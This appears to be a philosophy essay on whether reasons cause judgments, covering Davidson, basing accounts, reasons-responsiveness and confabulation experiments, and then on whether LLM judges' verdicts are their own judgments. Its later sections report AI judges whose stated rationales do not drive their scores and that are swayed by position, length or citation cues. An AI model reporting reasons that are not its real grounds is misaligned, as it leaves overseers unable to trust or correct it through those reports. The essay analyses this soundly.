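In the early 1960s, many philosophers denied that reasons could be causes. Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. One objection he had to meet, described by Speaks (2004) in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, was that a cause must be logically separate from its effect, whereas a desire to fail an essay already refers to failing it. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. For example, "The cause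 of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording alone, but it still describes one event causing another.

The other objection was that people need evidence to learn about causes but know their own reasons without it. Davidson replied that knowledge of a cause doesn't always come from evidence about similar cases. He also thought that people can be wrong about their reasons, especially when they have two reasons for an act and like only one of them. Someone who poisons a suffering man may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive caused the act.

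Davidson later described a case in which a reason causes an action in the wrong way. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, and they would make sense of a decision to let go, but he never decided to. Bill Brewer, who retells the story, observes that the belief and desire give the climber a reason to let go, but that this fact is causally irrelevant to what happens.

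Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an action "in the right way", and he despaired of saying exactly what that way is. *On deviant causal chains* holds that a causal theory doesn't need a general criterion for what counts as the right way.

### Basing a belief on a reason

When Mara grades the essay, she writes a mark and believes that the essay deserves it. For beliefs, the counterpart of Davidson's "because" is the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Most epistemologists think a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason. Mara has good grounds for her verdict even if she holds it only because of the grudge, but in that case her belief is not justified.

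Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, distinguishes four kinds of account. The table applies them to Mara.

| Account | Mara bases her verdict on the missing evidence if |
|---|---|
| Causal | her awareness of the missing evidence produces or sustains the verdict |
| Doxastic | the missing evidence seems to her a good reason for the verdict |
| Dispositional | she would tend to revise the verdict on learning that the essay does cite evidence |
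| Avowal | she would give the missing evidence as her reason if someone asked |

The doxastic and avowal accounts would credit Mara with judging for the stated reason, provided she was sincere, even if her grudge alone caused the judgment. This is a serious drawback of both accounts. Vahid reports in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation* that almost all epistemologists give causation some role.

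The causal and dispositional accounts can also disagree. Suppose the missing evidence and the grudge both sustain Mara's verdict, and either alone would be enough. The missing evidence is then one of the verdict's causes, but finding evidence in the essay wouldn't change her mind, because the grudge would keep the verdict in place. McCain (2012) argues that an interventionist view of causation can deal with such cases, as well as with deviant chains. On this view, one thing causes another if changing the first, while suitably controlling other influences, would change the second. In Mara's case, one could ask whether adding evidence to the essay would change her verdict if she had no grudge.

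Causal accounts also have to cover reasons that people have forgotten or never noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who believes that tigers are native to Asia but no longer remembers why. A causal theorist can say the belief still rests on whatever first produced it. Alternatively, the person may now have a different reason, namely that feeling sure about such things has proved reliable. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, imagines customers whom subliminal messages cause to believe that a bar sells hot pretzels. If the customers respond to such messages reliably, Korcz thinks one might plausibly say they know about the pretzels, in which case their belief rests on a reason they couldn't state.

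One of the two standard objections that Korcz discusses is a case from Keith Lehrer. A lawyer trusts tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of a murder. He goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. He recognizes that it is sound, but the crime is so horrible that the argument alone could never convince him. Only his faith in the cards keeps him believing. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent through the argument, even though it does not cause his belief. Defenders of causal accounts usually deny that he knows. They can grant that he has a proof and can explain it, but he would have believed the same thing if the proof had been worthless.

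The other standard objection is again deviance. Suppose Mara notices that the essay cites no evidence. This reminds her of the student's sloppiness, then of the rudeness, and she becomes so angry that she is convinced the essay deserves to fail. The missing evidence does support her conclusion, but it caused that conclusion by making her angry rather than by seeming to support it.

*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* combines two of the accounts to exclude such cases. The reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person takes it to support the belief. Mara's anger fails the second condition. But that condition also contains a "because", so the same problem may return. Mara might take the missing evidence to support a fail, feel ashamed of having taught the student so badly, and reach her verdict because of that shame.

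### Responding to different reasons

Another approach is to consider what Mara would have done if the reasons had been different. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza use this idea to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. They require "guidance control", which means that the mechanism leading to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, is the agent's own and responds to reasons.

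They focus on the mechanism because a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. For example, a hypnotist might want the student to fail and plan to take control of Mara if she starts to lean towards a pass. If she reads the essay, finds no evidence and fails it, the hypnotist never acts. Mara could not have passed the essay, but the mark still came from her reading of it. To find out whether that mechanism responds to reasons, we have to keep it fixed, leave out the hypnotist, and ask what mark it would have produced for a better essay.

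Fischer and Ravizza's account, moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets different standards for recognising reasons (receptivity) and for acting on them (reactivity). If Mara were responsible only when she would pass the essay whenever there was sufficient reason to, laziness or weakness of will would excuse her, which seems wrong. But requiring her to respond to a reason in just one imaginary case would be too weak, since a person whose grasp of reasons was mostly deranged might still do that.

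Receptivity requires an understandable pattern in what a person counts as a reason. Mara would count a quoted letter, a census figure or a reference to a good history as a reason to pass the essay. If she counted two sources as a reason but not three, and could not explain why, an observer would doubt that she was recognising reasons at all. The pattern must also have some grounding in reality, and for the person to be morally responsible, it must include some moral reasons.

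The standard for reactivity is much weaker. It requires only one possible case in which Mara has sufficient reason to pass the essay, recognises that reason, and passes the essay because of it. Fischer and Ravizza argue that reactivity is a single general capacity, so a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. A tired teacher therefore still meets the condition if she sees that an essay deserves a pass but fails it to avoid writing a longer report.

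If Mara's reading of the essay produced the mark, different evidence in the essay would have changed it, but if her grudge produced the mark, that evidence would have made no difference. Mara might still have set the grudge aside for another reason, such as a warning that a colleague would check the marks. She could then be morally responsible for failing the student even though nothing in the essay could have changed her verdict. Judging the essay on its merits requires the process that produces the mark to respond to reasons about the essay.

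Finally, the mechanism must be Mara's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, Mara must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world. She must also accept that others can fairly praise or blame her for how she uses that agency. Finally, she must base this view of herself on evidence in an appropriate way, so the account itself depends on the basing relation. If the hypnotist had implanted a new way of reading essays overnight, she might grade with great sensitivity to evidence, but the grading would not yet be hers.

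Alfred Mele, whom Fischer answers in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, objected to the weak standard for reactivity with the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house for years and can't bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door. Fred would run outside if the house caught fire. He recognises good reasons to leave and would act on at least one of them, so the condition seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding. One reply is that terror of the fire would bring a different mechanism into operation, so his escape would show nothing about the mechanism that keeps him at home. That may be right, but there is no agreed rule for telling one mechanism from another, so the reply is too easy to make. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues instead for a much stronger requirement called "regular reasons-responsiveness".

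Derk Pereboom's objection uses two cases of manipulation. In the first, neuroscientists control a man called Plum from moment to moment so that he reasons his way to a murder. In the second, they only design him at the start of his life to reason that way later. Plum's reasoning may respond to reasons in both cases, but Pereboom thinks Plum is responsible in neither. As Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer replies that direct control prevents the reasoning mechanism from being Plum's own, but an initial design doesn't, so Plum can be responsible in the second case. Pereboom concedes that he had neglected the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Whether Fischer's reply succeeds depends on whether the timing of the manipulation matters that much.

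### Judging as answering a question

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about actions, but beliefs are not under voluntary control in the way actions are. If someone offered Mara a large sum to believe the essay was excellent, she would have a reason to want the belief but couldn't form it for that reason. So in what sense is her judgment something she does, rather than something that happens to her?

Several philosophers hold that people exercise agency in judging. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes beliefs, intentions and many emotions as "judgment-sensitive", meaning that a rational person would form them or give them up according to whether she judged there was reason for them. It therefore makes sense to ask her to justify these attitudes, but not to justify a headache.

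Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), starts from how people say what they believe. When a colleague asks Mara whether she thinks the essay should fail, she normally considers the essay rather than her own psychology, and she can answer by deciding whether it should fail. If she could find out what she thinks only by studying her past behaviour ("I have failed this student three times, so I evidently think he is weak"), she would be treating her belief as if it belonged to another person.

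Hieronymi (2004) argues in *Controlling Attitudes* that people have two robust forms of agency over their beliefs, even though nobody can believe at will. In her terms, to believe something is to have settled a question. Mara forms her belief by settling whether the essay deserves to fail, which is evaluative control. She can also act on her beliefs from outside, for example by covering students' names so that her grudges cannot influence her judgment. This is managerial control, and it resembles the control people have over ordinary objects. *Attitudinal Control* likewise holds that the capacity to respond to reasons is what matters for responsibility, and that this kind of control is in some respects more fundamental than voluntary control of the body.

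A causal test looks for what produced Mara's verdict, and her own account is only one piece of evidence. Answerability requires her to defend the verdict. When a colleague asks for her reasons in Hieronymi's sense, he is asking what she takes to settle the question. If he then shows her a footnote she overlooked that undercuts those reasons, "I was in a bad mood" would explain the verdict without defending it. She has to withdraw the verdict or find something else that supports it.

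Mara is answerable for the verdict even if the grudge produced it, because she still thinks the essay should fail. This also means the approach leaves Davidson's question open. She could defend the verdict honestly and well, and be ready to withdraw it if the defence failed, without having reached it through the reasons she now gives.

### How well people report what moved them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed research on how often people can identify the causes of their own choices, and added experiments of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people explain a judgment, they draw on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. Their explanation is right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

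In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint first (a weight twirling on a cord), and all of them credited that hint for their solution.

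Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to prompt particular answers later. After learning "ocean–moon", for example, a student was more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

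Many of those explanations could still have been true. Since 10% of students gave the target answer without a prompt, prompted students would probably have given about half of their target answers anyway. Even where the word pair changed the answer, it may have worked only because Tide was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the stimuli they tested may have been necessary but not sufficient, and that people may often have been right to call something else more important.

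Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers leaves less room for this defence. They asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so any difference in quality that the shoppers cited didn't exist. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everybody denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have suspected that position mattered but not wanted to look foolish.

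People also credit influences that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more powerful. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. This is good evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because the readers' reports of their own reactions were no different from an outsider's guess.

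The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results can't show how often people are wrong in general. The researchers' own predictions about which stimuli would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

These findings all compare groups, so they rarely show that any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

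Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including swaps they mentioned later or in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Even when the faces were dissimilar and participants could take as long as they liked, they immediately detected no more than 27% of swaps. Participants became suspicious after catching one swap, so excluding the trials after a first detection lowers the rate further.

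Explanations of swapped choices were about as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those features can't have been why they chose her. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, for example that the woman was smiling when the face in front of them was solemn. So at least some participants remembered something of what had attracted them.

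Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but been afraid to speak up. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect also persists when researchers account for attention and engagement. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the containers. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

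The similarity between the two sets of explanations shows that fluency, detail and confidence don't help distinguish truthful explanations from invented ones. It doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which invented explanations are normal and truthful ones need special proof. A person who says "I liked her smile" about the face she really chose may be right, even if she would have explained choosing the other face just as fluently.

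### Reasons that come after the verdict

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, extended this doubt to moral judgment. He proposed that moral reasoning usually follows moral judgments rather than causing them. In his social intuitionist model, a situation triggers an intuition, which he defines (as quoted by Lacewing) as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment" with no awareness of having weighed evidence. The person then looks for reasons to support that judgment, more like a lawyer than a scientist.

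His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say that this is wrong. They mention the risk of inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story excludes both, and often end by saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Their judgment evidently didn't depend on the reasons they gave first, since they kept it after giving those reasons up. They could still be responding to a reason they can't put into words, such as that the pair took a serious risk that happened to turn out well.

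Haidt thought people sometimes, though rarely, reason their way to a moral judgment that goes against their first intuition. He thought reasons change moral judgments more often through conversation, when one person's reasons trigger new intuitions in another.

Fine replied in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that deliberate reasoning can shape the automatic processes themselves. Someone who decides that a prejudice is unfair can learn to notice it and stop it from affecting their conclusions. Fine and the philosopher Jeanette Kennett developed this reply in 2009, arguing that a person makes a real moral judgment only if they can reflect on it and endorse or reshape it. They also argued that the evidence points to a complex interplay in which deliberation limits how far intuitions affect judgment.

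A defender of Haidt can answer that the decision to call a prejudice unfair may itself be an intuition with reasons added afterwards. If so, Kennett and Fine would have shown that some intuitions control others, but not that reasoning controls any. But the two claims are partly about different things, since Haidt's is about what usually produces a verdict and Kennett and Fine's is about a capacity. A person can have a capacity without using it most of the time. For example, a driver who brakes automatically at a red light can still decide to go through it on the way to a hospital.

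In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defends the practice of constructing reasons after acting. He accepts that people often act from habit, instinct or social norms and then construct beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. But habits and norms can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. When people work out what would have justified an action and adopt the answer, they make some of that information available for later reasoning. Cushman calls the constructed beliefs and desires a useful fiction because they didn't cause the action, but adopting them may help people do better afterwards.

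In Mara's case, this means a reason can start as an excuse and later become a cause. Suppose she failed the essay only out of resentment, and cited the missing evidence because it was the most respectable fault she could find. After writing this down, she looks for evidence in the next thirty essays and fails two for lacking it, both from students she likes. Her comment on the first essay is still a false explanation of why she failed it. Cushman's argument also applies only if the first response contained something worth learning. A habit of caution around strangers' dogs probably does, but Mara may learn nothing from her grudge except how to find better excuses.

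Stafford questioned how common such rationalization is in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, a commentary published with Cushman's article. The experiments leave room for doubt because they mostly use cases in which people have little reason to prefer one option, or in which the experimenter has interfered with the outcome.

### Missing a cause while responding to reasons

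A person can overlook something that affected their judgment and still judge in response to good reasons. Suppose Mara and a colleague, Jonas, each mark four versions of an essay out of 100. The versions differ only in whether they cite evidence and whether the handwriting is neat.

| | Evidence, neat | Evidence, untidy | No evidence, neat | No evidence, untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 70 | 64 | 50 | 44 |
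| Jonas | 65 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

Mara says she marks essays on their evidence and sincerely denies that handwriting affects her. She is wrong, because poor handwriting lowers a student's mark by six points. But evidence is worth twenty points, and with a pass mark of 60 it determines whether each of these essays passes. Jonas says he marks down untidy work and ignores evidence. His report is accurate, but he doesn't respond to the reasons that matter most in a history essay.

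Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman in which people responded to argument without noticing. High school students who agreed about busing children to integrate schools discussed the issue with another student, who was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared persuasive arguments for the opposite side. Opinions shifted sharply, and most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the experimenters asked them to recall their earlier opinions, and warned that they would check, those students on average remembered having opposed busing. None said that the discussion had changed their mind. Social pressure may have contributed, but some students nodded along to the arguments, so they were probably responding to reasons even though they misreported what had happened.

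The stocking experiment is compatible with this too. Position could decide the choice because the four pairs were identical. If one pair had had a hole, shoppers would presumably have rejected it wherever it lay. So an influence that people don't report may affect their choice only when their reasons are evenly balanced, but experiments that keep the reasons balanced can't show how large an imbalance it could overcome. Mara's six-point penalty would cause an untidy essay that deserved a 62 to fail, and she would probably explain the fail by saying that the evidence was thin.

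Mara's marks for other students also don't settle why she failed the rude one. They show that she can recognise evidence and act on it, but in this case she may have acted on her grudge instead. To find out, someone would have to add the evidence to the rude student's essay, give it to her while she was still angry, and see whether she passed it.

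## Whether the verdicts count as the model's own judgment

The test proposed for Mara also works on a self-judging model, since an experimenter can change the answer and see whether the score changes. But a sceptic might think it unnecessary. If a model's rationales don't determine its verdicts, that alone may seem to show that the verdicts aren't its own judgments. The argument runs as follows:

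1. A verdict is a subject's own exercise of judgment only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the subject's own.
2. In a self-judging model, the written rationale is where any such responsiveness lies.
3. The rationale does not drive the verdict.
4. So the verdict is not the model's own judgment.

The argument is valid if premise 2 means that *only* the rationale is responsive to reasons. Otherwise, something else in the model might respond to reasons and produce the verdict.

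Premise 3 is too general. It is true of judges that give the verdict first, as in most of the label experiments, but when judges write their reasons first, the results depend on the task. Qwen3-235B's grades for chemistry answers matched an edited checklist as often as its own, but its fact-checking verdicts rarely followed edits. So the sceptic can claim only that some verdicts don't depend on the rationale, and needs the other premises to show that those verdicts aren't judgments. None of these experiments had a model judge its own answers.

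### Verdicts with no written reasons

Premise 2 is the weakest step. Mara could fail an essay for its lack of evidence without writing any comments, and she would still be responding to the missing evidence. In a language model, the answer under review can likewise affect the score directly, without going through the stated reasons. Premise 2 is true only if this direct effect is never a response to reasons.

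Researchers can test this with judges that write no rationale, because any responsiveness those judges have must lie in the bypass. The test needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 such pairs for *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, both written by GPT-4o, so differences in style reveal little about which is correct.

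*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested several judges on this benchmark, scored so that chance is 50%. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, output only a label and a confidence and picked the correct answer 61.1% of the time. A reward model of about the same size, which outputs only a number, reached 76.4%. A preference for longer answers can't explain either figure, because the longer answer was correct in only 46.7% of pairs.

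To get a sense of scale, suppose a judge can tell which answer is correct in a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

Qwen3-8B would score 61.1% if it recognised the correct answer in about 22% of pairs and guessed on the rest. For the reward model's 76.4%, the share is about 53%. Real judges probably have partial information about many pairs rather than full information about a few, but even 22% contradicts premise 2. Some of a judge's ability to favour correct answers doesn't depend on a written rationale.

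Judges that write before deciding are not dramatically better. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of open models on 620 pairs of answers. The extra 270 pairs use answers from Claude-3-class models, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). The table shows how often four of the judges were correct, how often they chose the same answer after the two were swapped, and how often they were correct in both orders. The last column divides the third figure by the second.

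| Judge | Correct | Same choice in both orders | Correct in both orders | Correct when the choice was stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 69% | 47% | 68% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 66% | 79% | 55% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 67% | 72% | 53% | 74% |
| JudgePanel-14B | 74% | 83% | 68% | 82% |

The order of the answers changed Llama's verdict in about three pairs out of ten. In the remaining pairs, its verdict was correct about 68% of the time, well above the 50% that a consistent preference unrelated to correctness would give. So Llama responds to correctness in some comparisons and to position in others.

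Some scores are higher than these. JudgePanel reached 78% with extra training on data resembling the benchmark, and the judge that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained reached 82%.

GPT-4o judged its own answers on the original 350 pairs, so its result is the closest of these to self-judging. Tan and colleagues describe it as only slightly better than chance. But they counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers, so a judge guessing afresh each time would have scored about 25%. The selection of questions also worked against GPT-4o, since it couldn't answer any of them reliably. A model in the self-rewarding loop often compares answers whose faults are easier to see, such as a missing example. Its verdicts on those could be much more responsive than GPT-4o's were here, though it would presumably still struggle wherever it didn't know the right answer.

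Stronger models do well on related tasks. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the reference pass-or-fail decision on 85.5% of proofs, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with human scores. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty steps in reasoning, which is closer to recognising a specific reason. GPT-5.4 achieved a combined score of 83.9 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was usually right, but it missed over a third of the real faults. These models were checking supplied work with reasoning switched on, so the results provide little evidence about the bypass, but they make it hard to maintain that language models can't respond to quality at all.

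### When cues also affect the verdict

A judge that changes its verdict because of a date label is responding to something other than the quality of the answer, but it may still be responding to quality as well. GPT-5.5 usually preferred an answer with added citations when the content was otherwise the same, yet it also chose a complete answer over an incomplete one almost every time. A cue such as a date label or added citations may decide close cases and have little effect when one answer is clearly better.

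A judge's verdicts can also be stable without depending on which answer is better. Nandakishore also tested CLM-v0.1-8B, a judge that compares numerical representations of the answers instead of generating a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed CLM's choice in only 0.02% of comparisons, compared with 22% for Qwen3-8B, and length had almost no effect on CLM's choices. But CLM picked the correct answer in only 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, so it was insensitive to relevant features too. By contrast, Qwen3-8B chose the longer answer 56% of the time across several benchmarks, but only 34% of the time when the shorter answer was better.

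A judge could reach accurate verdicts by relying on features that merely accompany correctness. For instance, wrong answers to mathematics problems may contain more abrupt changes of direction, and a judge could learn to penalize those without checking the mathematics. JudgeBench pairs answers from the same model, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. A stricter test would introduce one error into a correct answer without changing its style. Vasava and Jiang come close to this with their edited summaries, although they kept only the errors that changed the rating.

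*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises another objection, from epistemology, and argues that the outputs of language models lack the basing relation. Models sometimes act correctly while giving faulty explanations, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. This is good evidence that the actions were not based on the stated explanations, but not that they had no basis, because a correct action may rest on information that the model used but didn't state. Concluding that the actions had no basis at all would require something like premise 2.

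Philosophers who hold the "taking" account of inference would require more than sensitivity. On this account, which *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) explains, a thinker who draws a conclusion must take the premises to support it. A judge might detect an error and lower the score without taking the error to be a reason for doing so. Whether this requirement rules out the bypass depends on what taking involves. Paul Boghossian, who developed the account, denies that taking requires a thought about one's own thoughts, so a judge wouldn't necessarily have to write "this error counts against the answer" or represent that sentence internally. But nobody has specified what network activity would amount to taking without such a thought.

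Sekatskaya (2026) thinks in *Against Coercion* that interpretability research already shows deliberation without text. She cites work by Gurnee and colleagues on an internal workspace that Claude models use for multi-step problems before writing anything. This work supports the possibility that a verdict comes from several interacting internal steps. She calls the evidence decisive, which seems too strong, because the dispute is largely about whether such steps resemble deliberation in the relevant ways. A model also might not use the workspace when it scores an answer.

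The rationale is still the only place where an ordinary reader can see a judge responding to reasons, but the rest of premise 2 fails. The argument therefore shows only that the stated reasons may not be the reasons for the verdict, so the verdict could still be a judgment.

### Driving and responsiveness come apart

Responsiveness neither requires a rationale that drives the score nor follows from having one, though the sceptical argument seems to assume it does both. Suppose four invented judges each score a good answer about stale bread and a flawed answer of the same length. An experimenter then replaces each judge's rationale for the good answer with a harsh one that states no score.

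| Judge | Good answer | Flawed answer | Good answer with harsh rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons on the page | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Recites the rubric | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Judges silently | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Scores by length | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The judge that writes out its reasoning writes that an answer doesn't explain the starch, then lowers the score because of what it wrote. If this process counts as the model's own, this is the clearest case of judgment.

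A judge that recites its rubric writes "relevant, covers the question, well organised" about every answer. This text determines the score, since harsher text would lower it. But the answer doesn't affect the text, so nonsense would get the same score. An experimenter who only edited the rationales would see the score change and pass this judge. Those edits can't reveal that the rationales are unrelated to the answers.

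There is some evidence of recitation in real judges. For example, o3-mini praised an advertisement headed "Under 100 Characters" without checking its length. The bunching of scores at 4 in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may be another example, though an honest judge's scores would also bunch if most of the answers were about equally good.

A judge that checks each criterion in a rubric against an answer is responding to that answer, even if it uses the rubric's exact words and adds nothing of its own. A judge could also recite the rubric without applying it. The only way to tell which it is doing is to give it different answers and see whether its judgments change.

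The silent judge detects the flaw through the bypass and would have given the same score whatever it wrote. Its rationale may correctly report the flaw or may be invented. On premise 1, its verdict is a better candidate for the model's own judgment than the verdict of the judge that recites, even though its rationale fails the driving test. Anyone who relied on its rationales for oversight would still have a problem, because correcting them would not change its scores.

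The judge that scores by length fails both tests. Its verdicts could agree with human ratings on ordinary requests, where longer answers are often better, so an accuracy figure might not reveal the failure until someone held length constant. The sceptic's conclusion is right for this judge, but it follows from the score's dependence on length. The fact that the stated rationale doesn't affect the score gives it no further support.

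Most real judges will fall between these four. A judge's rationale can also drive the score while depending partly on chance. If a judge praises an answer on one run and criticizes the same answer on the next, each score follows from the rationale written before it, but the scores differ by chance and not because the judge had a reason to change its verdict.

### Whose standards the judge applies

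Premise 1 requires the process to be the subject's own as well as responsive. The ownership condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza. In a self-judging model, the developers supply the rubric, training gives the model its habits of judging, and a program combines the scores.

A rubric in the prompt doesn't by itself seem to make the verdict any less the model's own, but it does change what is being judged. A teacher who grades with an exam board's mark scheme still has to judge whether the essay meets it. She judges that the essay deserves a 4 under the scheme, and she may privately think the scheme is foolish. A self-judging model's score of 4 may at most express a judgment that the answer meets four of the listed conditions. This leaves open whether the model has any view about which conditions matter. Kimi K2's developers leave some room for such a view, because K2 can weigh the optional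 rubrics against its "internal priors".

A harder problem is that training can instill a model's standards and also adjust whatever the model might use to question them. People also learn their standards from others, and a teacher's marks are still her own judgment even if a university taught her how to mark. But she can later reconsider what she learned, and she has other commitments from which to criticize it. Whether this difference matters is similar to a question Fischer and Pereboom dispute about manipulation at the start of a person's life.

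JudgePanel is an unusually clear example of judging that was trained into a model. Qian and colleagues had several models discuss pairs of answers, and kept about 8,500 discussions whose final verdict matched a human label. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model to write whole discussions by itself. One sample discussion is about how long 20 shirts take to dry if 5 shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16. One speaker prefers answer B because it is clearer. Another points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong. The speakers don't agree, and a final judge declares a tie.

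When the trained model writes such a text, it generates both a preference for B and a tie. The preference for B isn't plausibly the model's own judgment, just as a novelist doesn't believe everything her characters say. So a verdict isn't the model's own just because the model produced it. The tie is more plausibly its own, because it comes after the objections and determines what the judge outputs. This suggests deciding whether a verdict is the model's own by how it governs what the model does next, regardless of where its standards came from.

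Models treat their earlier answers differently when those answers are presented as their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its initial answer if it could see it. The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to another model. The tested model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the initial answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, not a significant difference. This looks like a simple form of ownership, but it depends on the label, as did the favourable treatment of "own" work that Chae and colleagues found.

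### Several samples and one model

The self-rewarding loop averages three scores for each answer. If two runs give a 4 and one gives a 5, the average is 4.33. No run gave that score and no rationale supports it, so it may seem odd to call it the model's judgment. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) objects more generally that random sampling is not choice, and that picking the most frequent of several outputs is not the same as endorsing it.

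Whether the verdicts count as the model's own judgment depends on what "the model" means. It could mean a single run, with its own rationale and score. It could also mean the trained network together with the grading prompt, which has a stable tendency to give certain scores, or the whole system, including the program that averages the scores.

In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so the model had not made a choice specific to any one run. It had only a probability for each option. When the researchers let the model sample a choice and left it in the text, its later preference followed that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations followed it too. Similarly, a model judging answers has only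 a probability for each possible score until it writes one down, although one score may be practically certain.

If "the model" means the network's tendency, averaging several runs estimates its judgment better than a single run does. Suppose a judge's expected scores are 3.8 for answer A and 3.5 for answer B, and single scores vary around these values roughly normally, with a standard deviation of 0.9. One score for each answer then puts A ahead 59% of the time, averages of three do so 66% of the time, and averages of 100 do so 99% of the time. The program that averages the scores reduces the effect of chance on the ranking without adding a standard of its own.

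If "the model" means a tendency across runs, it has no single rationale, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the rationale" drove it. One can only ask whether rationales drive the scores in individual runs, and whether the mix of rationales changes appropriately when the answer changes. If "the model" means a single run, each score has one rationale, but the run ends once the score is written and doesn't produce the ranking that trains the next version.

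### Whether language models can judge at all

Some philosophers would reject the question before considering rationales. Keshet argues that only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible, and that such an agent's thoughts must mean something to it, as a person's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to that person. A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical relations between tokens, have no point of view from which to endorse an output, and select continuations by probability, even when they write out steps of reasoning.

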